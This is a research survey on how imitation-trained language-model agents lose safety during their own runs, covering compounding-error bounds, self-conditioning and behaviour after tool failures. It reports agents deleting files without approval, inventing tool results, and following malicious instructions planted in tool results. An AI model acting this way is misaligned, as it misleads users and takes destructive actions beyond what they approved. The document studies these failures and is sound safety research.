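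The cloned policy's other version shows how a tiny error in single-step choices can ruin a run without any drift. At crossings with signals, the policy gave waiting only a slightly higher probability than moving, an error that would barely show up in a test of its predicted probabilities. When the agent always took the most likely action, it sometimes waited forever, because its surroundings hardly changed and it kept making the same choice. Its success rate fell to 34.4%. Sampling from the predicted probabilities let it move eventually.

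### When imitating safe runs was enough

The main evidence on the other side comes from simulated robots. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) used recorded runs from 15 tasks in a standard benchmark. In some tasks a robot has to move without going too fast, and in others it has to reach targets or follow a path while avoiding hazards. The benchmark adds up the violations in each run and sets a limit of 20 or 25 on the total. A trained policy counts as safe if its average total stays within that limit.

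A policy that imitated all the recorded runs met the budget on only two of the 15 tasks. A policy that imitated only the runs truly within budget met it on 12, including eight of the nine tasks the researchers chose for closer analysis. The table gives the average cost for some of the largest improvements and for all three tasks where this second policy failed.

| Task | Budget | Imitating all runs | Imitating only safe runs |
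|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 | 3 |
| Ant | 20 | 175 | 6 |
| Hopper | 20 | 131 | 18 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 77 | 21 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 37 |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 67 | 33 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 159 | 44 |

Keeping whole runs seems to have mattered a lot. Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting each recorded step separately, in proportion to $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ estimates how much better the action is than the usual one and $\beta$ controls how strongly $A$ affects the weight. Even when they based $A$ on the exact cost, the average cost reached 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a budget of 20. Selecting short safe segments met the budget on only two of the 15 tasks. They argue that avoiding a hazard usually takes several coordinated steps, and that a complete safe run contains all of them while weighting each step separately breaks up the sequence.

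The safety standard also allowed a policy to commit some violations in every run, as long as the average stayed within budget. Haroon and Fleming's statistical upper bound on the chance that a given run would go over budget was 24.3% for policies that imitated only safe runs and 62.7% for policies that imitated all runs. So even when every demonstration was within budget, up to about a quarter of the policies' own runs may have gone over. An agent that can delete a shared folder needs a much stricter standard, because one violation may be enough to cause serious harm.

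A third reason is probably that these robots can return to familiar states. Their training runs and tests come from the same simulated task, so a robot that has recovered its position is back in a state it knows. A language-model agent's mistake normally stays in its prompt, so its history remains unfamiliar even after the agent has repaired the damage. The robot results therefore provide little evidence about self-conditioning.

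Imitation also tolerated some unsafe examples. Haroon and Fleming developed a way to select runs without a full set of safety labels. A model learns from comparisons of short clips which of two looks safer, and then scores whole runs. The researchers check 200 randomly chosen runs against the budget and use them to decide how far down the ranking they can go. They begin with the top 15% of runs and relax the threshold until a statistical test can no longer rule out too many unsafe ones. The procedure guarantees that

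$$\Pr\left[\text{the selection is certified and } u > \alpha\right] \le \delta,$$

where $u$ is the unsafe share of the selected runs. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, there is at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe.

This procedure also produced policies that met the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, although it could certify the data for only four of them. At a looser limit of 40% unsafe runs, imitation stayed within budget on 22 of 24 selections. Methods that favoured high-reward behaviour in the same data did worse, because unsafe runs often earned more reward. The same problem appeared on Hopper, where keeping only the higher-reward half of an uncertified selection raised the average cost to 82. Filtering an agent's demonstrations for task success could similarly favour unsafe shortcuts if they complete more tasks.

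On Swimmer, PointButton2 and PointCircle2, every run in the training data stayed within budget, but the resulting policies did not. In these cases, safe demonstrations produced unsafe behaviour in rollouts, though the tasks did not involve tools or language models. Haroon and Fleming attribute the PointButton2 and PointCircle2 failures to the available data, since no way of selecting runs produced a safe policy on either task. On Swimmer, however, a selection with 14.5% unsafe runs led to an average cost of 59, while a larger selection reduced it to 15. The additional data may have covered more of the states the robot reached, which would be consistent with drift, or it may have helped the policy learn the demonstrated behaviour. Results on Swimmer also varied widely between training runs.

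### Safety-tuned agents in live runs

Two other projects fine-tuned language-model agents for safety and then tested them in full runs. In both, the fine-tuned agents were safer than the original model, but neither project's main results show whether the agents lost some of the learned safety during the runs.

Kang and colleagues trained SCOPE, a computer-use agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, on 2,199 runs of ordinary tasks, 460 runs that avoided a planted hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals. They measured competence on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and safety on OS-BLIND, where harmless-looking instructions lead to harm in a risky setting.

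| Training data | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazard avoidance | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then RL on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

After fine-tuning on all three kinds of data, the agent still failed to avoid about a third of the attacks. Drift may have caused some of those failures, but the agent may also have never learned to recognise some of the dangers. The results don't include a score on demonstrated histories, which would be needed to tell these two causes apart.

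The 460 hazard-avoidance runs demonstrate how to notice a danger and continue safely, yet adding them to the ordinary tasks raised attack avoidance only from 6.7% to 13.0%. This small gain could mean that the agent failed to use in its own runs what the demonstrations taught, but a simpler possibility is that the lessons didn't transfer from the planted hazards to the different scenarios in OS-BLIND.

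The 81 refusals account for most of the gain, and a refusal often needs only one correct decision. Attack avoidance also counts any run in which the harm doesn't happen, including one where the agent gets lost before reaching the dangerous step, so the 66.3% isn't the share of runs that the agent completed safely. Replacing the hazard-avoidance runs with more refusals left attack avoidance about the same, at 66.7%, but cut OSWorld performance to 43.2%. The hazard-avoidance runs seem to help the agent keep working, even if the safety test barely measures what the agent learns from them.

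SafeEvolve (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) takes its examples from the agent's own runs, as does Yin and colleagues' FATE, which repairs an agent's failures. SafeEvolve first improves the agent's safety instructions and a library of reusable procedures. It then fine-tunes the model on runs that pass automatic checks for safety and usefulness, and continues with RL. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results, attacks on a Qwen3.5-4B agent succeeded 0.79% of the time, down from 2.37%, and the agent completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks, up from 59.79%. On AgentHarm, the agent's refusal rate rose from 28.98% to 83.83%.

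These results show that an agent can become safer in live runs after training that includes its own successful runs. The instructions, the training data and the RL all contributed to the final agent, so it's unclear from these results whether demonstrations from another source would have worked less well.

### How the cases compare

The table below grades each case against the four criteria for a clean case. It also includes SafeAgent, whose training made a 7-billion-parameter model much more likely to choose a safe action at fixed points in a run. None of the six cases meets all four criteria.

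| Case | Trained on safe demonstrations | Safe on demonstrated histories | Less safe in its own rollouts | Drift shown to be the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B tuned on AgentAlign | Yes | Partly: 91.4% safe when the harmful request came first | Partly: 82.4% after five tasks, though both scores come from live runs | No: the requests changed too, and the agent probably failed some tasks |
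| Cloned street-navigation policy | Mostly: the planner was designed to avoid collisions | Not shown | Not shown: collisions were frequent, but there is no score to compare them with | No: adding a policy's own runs helped an RL agent, with twice the data |
| Robots imitating only safe runs | Yes | Not shown | Partly: over budget on three of 15 tasks, though every demonstration was within budget | No |
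| SCOPE | Yes | Not shown | Not shown: about a third of attacks still succeeded | No |
| SafeEvolve | Yes, followed by RL | Not shown | Not shown: safety in live runs improved | No |
| SafeAgent | Yes | Yes, at fixed points in a run | Not shown | No |

A safety score on demonstrated histories would probably be the easiest missing evidence to obtain. For SCOPE, a tester could set aside some of the hazard-avoidance runs before training, then ask the trained agent for its next action at the moment each hazard appears. The tester could then run the same agent on the same tasks from the beginning to get the matching rollout score. If the agent avoided nearly all the hazards in the first test and many fewer in the second, the results would meet the first three criteria with one model and one set of tasks. Swapping histories between successful and failed runs could then test whether drift was the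 cause.

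## How small errors accumulate over many steps

Swapping histories can test whether drift caused a failure, but it can't predict how often drift should cause one. Imitation learning researchers have worked out the extremes. If an agent takes the wrong action on 1% of demonstrated steps, its own 50-step runs may average as few as half an error or as many as 25 errors, depending on where the errors fall and what the agent does after the first one. These results count errors of any kind, so they need some adjustment to apply to safety.

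### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound under behaviour cloning, and that the worst-case extra cost grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose that a run has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the agent's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the demonstrated steps. If $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, then

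$$\text{Cost}(\pi) \le \text{Cost}(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2.$$

The argument goes as follows:

1. The chances of a mismatch at each demonstrated step average $\epsilon$, so over the whole run they add up to $\epsilon T$.
2. Until its first mismatch, the agent passes through the same states as the demonstrator. The chance that it has departed by any given step is therefore at most $\epsilon T$.
3. A run that hasn't departed costs the same as the demonstrator's. A run that has departed can cost at most 1 more at each step.
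4. The extra expected cost at each step is therefore at most $\epsilon T$, and over $T$ steps it is at most $\epsilon T \times T$.

The argument assumes the worst about the states that follow a mismatch, so the demonstrations don't have to cover them. This makes it more useful for the shared-folder agent than the safety version of Yang and colleagues' bound, which put the rate of unsafe runs at zero. Here $\epsilon$ counts every mismatch, safe or unsafe, so it includes the harmless "36". The agent departs from the demonstration in 5% of runs, so at most 5% can end in an unapproved deletion, and 4% actually do.

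An agent can reach the quadratic limit if its errors all occur where they do the most damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which the total cost is $(1-\epsilon T)\,\text{Cost}(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$. This can happen if the agent goes wrong at the first step with probability $\epsilon T$ and then incurs the full cost at every step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, half the runs go wrong immediately and cost 50 each, so the average is 25 if the other runs cost nothing. This agent would still score 99% on a teacher-forced test, because it is right half the time at the first step and always right at the other 49.

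They also describe a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Its error rate is $\epsilon$ when the previous item is correct, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, their formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes in 50 steps, compared with 0.5 if the learner always received the correct previous item.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learned to steer in a racing game from a person's driving. The car came off the track three or four times a lap. A small steering error moved it off-centre, where the images looked unlike most of the training data and further errors were more likely. Overfitting was not the problem, since the model's error on new images was close to its training error, and more demonstrations didn't keep the car on the track.

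### When the agent can recover

The cost grows much more slowly if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound,

$$\text{Cost}(\pi) \le \text{Cost}(\pi^*) + u\,\epsilon' T,$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the chance of a mismatch in the agent's own runs, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

The derivation of this bound compares two runs, one where the demonstrator takes over after step $t$ and one where it takes over after step $t-1$. The runs differ only in who acts at step $t$, so their expected costs are equal if the agent and the demonstrator would choose the same action, and otherwise differ by at most $u$. Repeating this comparison for every step replaces the demonstrator with the agent one step at a time, and the differences add up to at most $u\epsilon' T$.

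For the shared-folder agent, $u$ depends on which mistake it makes. A careful person who took over with the 140-file listing on the screen would notice the wrong number and search again, so the mistyped search would add one step. If the agent had already deleted all 140 files and there was no backup, a person taking over could not help. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

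Even if the demonstrator can recover from errors, the agent also needs a low error rate in the states it reaches in its own runs, which teacher-forced scoring doesn't measure. DAgger is designed to reduce this error rate directly by having the demonstrator label states from those runs.

Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long a mistake can keep causing trouble, rather than as the number of steps in the run. If each mistake puts the agent off course for three steps, a 50-step run with a 1% error rate will have about 1.5 off-course steps on average ($50 \times 0.01 \times 3$). By this reasoning, a long run of short, separate tasks can be less risky than a shorter run in which every action depends on the ones before it.

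### Fifty steps with a 1% error rate

Most agents probably fall between full recovery and complete failure. In the table, the assumed chance of an error is 1% at each step until the first error, and the rate in the left-hand column for the rest of the run.

| Error rate after the first error | Expected errors in 50 steps | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 0.5 | 39.5% |
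| 10% | 1.4 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 10.9 | 39.5% |

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and, until its first error, has a 1% chance of making an error at each step. The chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%. The average run has about 10.5 steps left after its first error, counting runs without an error as having none left. If the agent makes errors at a rate of $q$ per step after the first one, the expected number of errors per run is about $0.395 + 10.5q$.

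The 10% row might describe an agent whose mistake took it to an unfamiliar state, or one that makes more mistakes because its prompt contains an earlier one (self-conditioning). The tenfold rise in the error rate adds only about one error per run, because most runs have no errors and the rest have a limited number of steps left after their first error. The total in the last row is below the worst case of 25 because the first errors are spread across the run instead of all falling at the start.

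### Harmless slips and violations

The right-hand column of the table matters most for safety. If every error were a violation, a tester who counts a run as unsafe after one violation would give all three agents the same score, even though the last agent makes about twenty times as many errors as the first. Later violations can make the damage worse, but each unsafe run is counted only once. An agent whose behavior deteriorates after its first violation therefore has the same share of unsafe runs as one that immediately returns to normal.

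Drift can still raise that share if the first error isn't a violation, because the error can take the agent to states where violations are more likely. Typing "36" does no damage itself, but deleting the files without approval is a violation.

An example with invented rates shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a run has 30 steps, and that at each step on the demonstrated path the agent has a 5% chance of a harmless slip and a 0.1% chance of a violation. After a slip it never returns to the path, and its chance of a violation rises to 2% per step. If $s$ is the chance of a slip, and $v$ and $w$ are the chances of a violation on and off the path, then

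$$P(\text{no violation}) = (1-s)^T(1-v)^T + \sum_{k=1}^{T}(1-s)^{k-1}s\,(1-v)^k(1-w)^{T-k}.$$

The first term covers runs without a slip, and the sum covers runs whose first slip comes at step $k$. The table compares this agent with and without a tester who restores the demonstrated history after every step. All numbers are illustrative.

| Steps | Unsafe runs if held to the path | Unsafe runs if running freely |
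|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 25% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 55% |

In 30-step runs, drift makes unsafe runs about eight times as common, because 79% of free runs contain a slip and the average run spends about 14 steps off the path. A teacher-forced safety test would find one violation per thousand actions, but it would not reveal that a quarter of the agent's own runs are unsafe.

Two of the assumptions strongly affect this result. If the agent had a 50% chance of returning to the path at each step after a slip, only about 7.5% of 30-step runs would be unsafe. If violations were no more likely off the path than on it, the figure would stay at 3% however often the agent slipped. Drift could even make an agent safer, because an agent lost on the wrong screen may never reach a button that would cause harm.

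Lengthening the run from 10 steps to 30 roughly triples the share of unsafe runs when the agent is on the path, but multiplies it by more than five when the agent runs freely. Drift causes a violation only after a slip, and longer runs have both more chances to slip and more steps afterwards in which a violation can happen. Growth this fast in a real agent would therefore be some evidence of drift, but not enough alone. In many tasks, including the shared-folder task, the riskiest action comes at the end, and longer runs might be more likely to reach it.

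### When cloning avoids the extra dependence on length

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead ask how well a policy performs after training on a given number of demonstrations with log loss, the loss used in SFT. They show that, under certain conditions, the gap between the policy's performance and the demonstrator's doesn't have to grow with the length of the run.

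A simplified version of their argument treats each demonstration as a single test of the whole policy. Suppose that training chooses from a fixed list of candidate policies, that each candidate always takes the same action in the same state, and that the demonstrator's policy is on the list. Consider a candidate that would depart from the demonstrator at some point in a share $p$ of runs. Its chance of matching all $n$ demonstrations from start to finish is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With $N$ candidates, the chance that any policy this bad survives is at most $Ne^{-pn}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

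$$p = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, any surviving policy departs from the demonstration in at most about 1.7% of runs. This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, because a longer demonstration gives training more chances to rule out a bad policy as well as giving the agent more chances to make a mistake. If 1.7% of runs depart, the average error rate per step is much lower in runs of 1,000 steps than in runs of ten.

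If the total loss over a run is at most $R$, the extra loss is at most $Rp$. When each of the $T$ steps can add a loss of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, and this bound grows linearly with $T$ instead of quadratically. When a single violation makes the whole run a failure, $R$ is 1 and the bound is $p$, regardless of the run's length. In experiments that included an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not increase with the length of the run.

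This doesn't contradict the earlier bound. An agent with a fixed 1% error rate on demonstrated steps is still exposed to compounding errors. The newer result shows that, under its conditions, the same number of longer demonstrations can produce an agent with a lower error rate. Language-model agents meet some of these conditions better than others:

| Condition | Does it hold for language-model agents? |
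|---|---|
| The total cost of a run has a limit that doesn't grow with its length | Yes, if one violation makes the run a failure. No, if every deleted file adds to the cost. |
| The range of policies the model can learn doesn't become more complex in longer runs | Mostly. The same model chooses every action, though long tasks may need skills that short ones don't. |
| The model can represent the demonstrator's policy | Doubtful, especially if the demonstrator had information that the agent lacks. |
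| Training finds a policy that fits the demonstrations about as well as possible under the log loss | Partly. SFT uses this loss, but developers may stop early to preserve other abilities. |
| The demonstrations are independent runs on the same kinds of task, in the same environment, that the agent will meet in use | Often not. Filtering and editing also change which runs the agent learns from. |
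| The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state | Rarely. Without this condition, the extra cost can still avoid growing with length, but it generally falls more slowly as demonstrations are added. |

The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. Bagnell calls it "generally far too strict" for learning problems. The cloned street-navigation policy, for example, could not copy its planner perfectly because it lacked some of the planner's information. Safety corrections can cause a similar problem. When a second model criticises an unsafe action and the agent tries again, the new action may depend on criticism that is missing from the training history.

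Filtering causes a different problem. An agent might delete twelve files without checking who owns them, and all twelve might happen to belong to the user. A filter that checks only for actual harm would keep this run. An agent that copied it perfectly would delete files even when they belonged to someone else, without drifting from the demonstrated behaviour. A guarantee of close imitation therefore doesn't ensure safety if the demonstrations include unsafe behaviour.

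The numbers are also difficult to apply to a large language model. Its possible policies don't form a list of a million candidates, and a crude count of them would be so large that the bound would give no useful guarantee for an agent trained on a few hundred safety demonstrations. The result mainly removes a reason to assume that cloned agents must get worse as runs get longer. Researchers still need to measure whether a particular agent does.

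### Divergence from the teacher over a run

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far student models moved from their teachers during a run. The KL divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student acts in the environment and training moves its action probabilities closer to the teacher's in the states it reaches.

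The experiment used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 30 turns. For a student with 3 billion parameters, the divergence from its teacher rose consistently from one turn to the next. In students that learned successfully, the divergence measured over whole runs typically fell from about 1,000 to about 60 during training. Two smaller students, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, moved further from their teacher as training continued, and their success rate fell to nearly zero.

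Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the rise over a run. The student may be less able to imitate the teacher in later turns, or the teacher may become uncertain because the student has taken it to unfamiliar states. They argue that errors accumulate over turns in either case. The second would also affect safety training, because an uncertain teacher may give poor corrections in those states.

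The rise is consistent with accumulating errors, but it could have other causes. Later turns have longer histories and may involve harder decisions, so the two models might disagree more even if the student had made no mistakes. Isolating the effect of the student's errors would require repeating the measurement at the same turns on histories produced by the teacher.

Li and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary cloning, in which a 4-billion-parameter coding agent learned from a teacher's successful runs. On the agent's own runs, its average per-token divergence from the teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued. They interpret the rise as covariate shift, meaning that the agent reached states the training data did not cover. Overfitting to the teacher's runs could also have contributed, and the measurement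 used only 100 tasks with one run each.

Neither experiment measured safety, and a larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous behaviour. Wording the same plan differently may add a lot to the divergence without changing what the agent does, while typing "36" instead of "365" might add very little, even if the agent then deletes 140 files.

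## How agents behave in states the demonstrations never showed

The drift calculation assumed that violations become twenty times as likely once an agent leaves the demonstrated path. That number was invented, and none of the experiments below measures the real increase for an agent trained to act safely. But they show that language models make more errors after earlier errors, and that agents carry on after a tool has failed. Some unfamiliar states do almost no damage, so the effect depends on what is unfamiliar about them.

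### Three sources of unfamiliarity

The shared-folder agent could reach an unfamiliar state in any of these ways:

| What is unfamiliar | Shared-folder example | A safe response |
|---|---|---|
| The environment has changed | The delete tool used to move files to a recoverable bin, but now erases them | Read the tool's new description and tell the user |
| A tool result is an error or a surprise | The owner lookup returns an error message instead of names | Stop and explain that the check failed |
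| The history contains the agent's own mistakes | The agent searched for 36 days instead of 365 and has a list of 140 files | Notice the wrong number and search again |

The changed delete tool and the failed lookup can cause errors even when an agent has followed the demonstration perfectly. A tester can also create both without a rollout, by editing a demonstration and asking the agent for its next action. The agent itself causes the mistyped search, so how often it happens depends on the policy. The mistyped search also adds two unfamiliar things to the history, the long listing and the agent's own mistake, and only the mistake can cause self-conditioning.

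### When tools change or fail

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents that answer questions about places in Beijing respond to changed environments and surprising results. The agents had twelve tools to look up details such as phone numbers, map coordinates and ticket prices. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by SFT on runs in which the tools always worked, and another by RL, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the correct format. They then changed one aspect of the environment at a time and tested both agents on new questions.

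Some changes made almost no difference. When the tools returned loosely worded text instead of structured data, the SFT agent answered about 82% of questions correctly, the same as before. The RL agent scored about 90%, one point below its usual accuracy.

Changes in what a tool did were more harmful. In one test, a ticket-price tool kept its familiar name, but its new description ruled out using it for ticket prices. The original model called this tool at a rate of 1.6%, the RL agent at 4.8% and the SFT agent at 23.4%. A shared-folder agent with the same weakness could permanently erase files by repeating an action that was safe when it was demonstrated.

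In another test, a tool reported that it was obsolete and named its replacement. The SFT agent often treated this message as a success and invented the result it had expected. Its accuracy fell by 45 points. The RL agent usually switched to the new tool at once.

The test most relevant to safety involved fatal errors, where a tool the agent needed returned an unrecoverable error and no other tool could do the job. The correct response was to say that it couldn't complete the task. A separate language model judged whether the agent did so.

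| Training | Refused after a fatal error |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.2% |
| SFT, 200 steps | 0.3% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 0.2% |
| SFT, 800 steps, with 30% of the data altered | 99.6% |

The RL agent rarely refused either. In the runs that Lv and colleagues examined, the SFT agent answered as though the error message were an ordinary result, while the RL agent often acknowledged that the tool wasn't available but still made up an answer. A shared-folder agent that behaved like the RL agent might write that the owner lookup had failed and then delete the files.

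RL therefore made the agent better at noticing the failure but did not make it stop. The agent had practised in states produced by its own actions, and its training environment returned error codes when calls failed, so a lack of practice with errors does not fully explain why it continued. Lv and colleagues blame the reward, which treated every question as answerable and gave the agent no reason to refuse.

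The last row of the table comes from a method that alters the demonstrations by changing some tool names and descriptions, inserting surprising results followed by a recovery, and inserting fatal errors followed by a refusal. Training with only the recoveries evidently didn't teach the agent when to give up, since it left the refusal rate at 1.7%, while training with only the refusals raised it to 99.2%.

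On three tests with solvable tasks, the agent trained on all the alterations scored only 4 to 10 points below its accuracy in the unchanged environment, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. But its training included fatal errors much like those it was tested on. The 99.6% therefore shows how well SFT can work when the demonstrations cover a situation, but is weak evidence about situations they leave out.

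The SFT agent's original demonstrations contained no refusals, so it had learned that every task ends with an answer. Its failure to refuse therefore does not reflect lost safety training either.

### Self-conditioning in a simple task

The clearest evidence that a model's past errors cause new ones comes from a task that uses no tools. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure execution, meaning how reliably a model carries out a plan, separately from its ability to make the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −5, the correct total is 14 after the first word and 9 after the second.

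They used two scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model adds the latest number correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. Because turn accuracy doesn't count an old mistake again, it can show whether a model is making new ones.

They first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of $p$ per turn, the number of turns before half the runs contain a mistake is

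$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is about 69 turns for $p = 0.99$. The models' accuracy wasn't constant, however. Their turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

The fall could have come from the growing length of the prompt or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share of them were wrong. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The prompt contained the same number of turns whatever the error rate, so the comparison worked like this:

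1. If every earlier answer is correct, any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the length of the history.
2. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the further fall comes from the errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the researchers added more errors to that history.

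Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B), were nearly perfect at turn 100 when given a history with no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of larger models being good at continuing whatever pattern they find in the prompt. If the pattern includes mistakes, the most likely continuation may be another mistake.

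Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. It may also help that the software removes their earlier reasoning from the prompt, so they approach each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Models without this RL training still got worse when prompted to reason step by step, so writing out reasoning isn't enough by itself.

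Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no training. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the prompt and contained errors of their own. Removing older turns from the prompt helped because the model needs only the latest total in this task. Removing older turns from the shared-folder agent's prompt might remove the mistyped search, but it could also remove the user's instructions or the list of files the user had agreed to delete.

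They also read annotated records of failed agent runs on more realistic tasks. They estimate that self-conditioning or something like it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld's household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running totals. An agent may repeat a mistake because it never understood the task, and nobody replaced the mistakes in these runs to see whether the agent would recover.

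### Repeating an earlier wrong answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler way that past errors can cause problems, where a model settles on an answer because that answer has already appeared in the conversation. In their main test, the user asks a question, the conversation shows the model giving a wrong answer, and the user asks the same question again. The researchers repeated this exchange up to ten times and, for multiple-choice questions, picked the wrong answer at random from the options. The table gives the average accuracy of three small models over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

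| Model | No earlier mistakes | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 49.3% |

Earlier mistakes affected larger commercial models to very different degrees. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, two earlier mistakes reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 46% to 17%, but reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 85% to 79%.

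Much of the damage came from copying. The researchers gave seven small models difficult science questions with four options each and showed them the same wrong answer five times. Between 65% and 94% of the models' wrong answers then matched the one they had seen. If their wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three incorrect options, a third would have matched.

Copying can't explain the running-total results in the same way, because the correct total normally changes every turn and repeating an old one doesn't help. Pigeonholing is more like an agent repeating its 36-day search when the user asks it to look again than an agent moving on from the bad search to an unapproved deletion.

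Correct answers in the conversation also made the models' later answers less varied. Careful steps in a demonstrated history might similarly make the next careful step more likely. If so, an agent would look safer when a tester supplies a clean history than in a run where it must produce the careful steps itself.

Nam and colleagues then trained the three small models by RL on questions with wrong answers inserted into the conversation. This worked well when wrong answers were inserted again in testing. After three of them, Gemma-2-2B answered 33.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 4.0% after the same kind of RL without inserted wrong answers.

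The gains were smaller and less consistent when the models made the mistakes themselves. In the next test, each model attempted a question three times, with its own earlier answers left in the conversation. The table gives the scores on the same science questions after the third attempt.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary RL | RL with inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15.2% | 26.8% | 34.8% |
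| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.9% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |

Gemma-2-2B answered 16 more of 198 questions correctly after training with inserted mistakes than after ordinary RL, but the other two models each answered only two more. On a social reasoning benchmark, scores after the two kinds of training differed by two points or less.

Nam and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between recovering from a bad context and correcting one's own mistake. An inserted mistake is often on a question the model can answer, so the model only has to ignore the mistake. The model's own mistakes are mostly on questions it finds hard, so ignoring its earlier answer doesn't give it the right one.

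The same could apply to the shared-folder agent. If developers insert mistyped searches into its training data and teach it to search again, this might help when the agent knows what the user wants but mistypes the number. It would probably help less if the agent searched for 36 days because it had misunderstood the request.

### Whether thinking protects other models

The evidence that thinking removes self-conditioning comes from tests of Qwen3 models on the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues also tested other thinking models, including GPT-5, but only on how many additions they could do in a single turn, where no earlier answers could influence them.

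Later evidence is mixed at best, and thinking doesn't protect every model from every kind of earlier error. Nam and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, and two earlier mistakes still cut its accuracy on the spatial reasoning problems from 65% to 38%. This doesn't contradict the Qwen3 result, because the model could copy the earlier answer, and the inserted answer was usually its own most common mistake. A larger thinking allowance might also have helped.

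*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites the Qwen3 finding but doesn't test it, because its experiments used Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. The experiments show a different problem, in which a model carries an old mistake forward without making a new one. The model processes a ledger of up to 400 records and numbers each one. In 20 runs without interference, it never misnumbered a record.

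Serval then added 10 to the record number in one of the model's own lines, at or soon after step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and had not corrected itself 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct number came before every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

By Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, the model made no further mistakes after the alteration, because each number was one more than the last. This may be the closest parallel to the shared-folder agent. That agent can be as careful after typing "36" as it was before and still treat the wrong files as it would have treated the right ones, because it continues to act as if its list contained old files.

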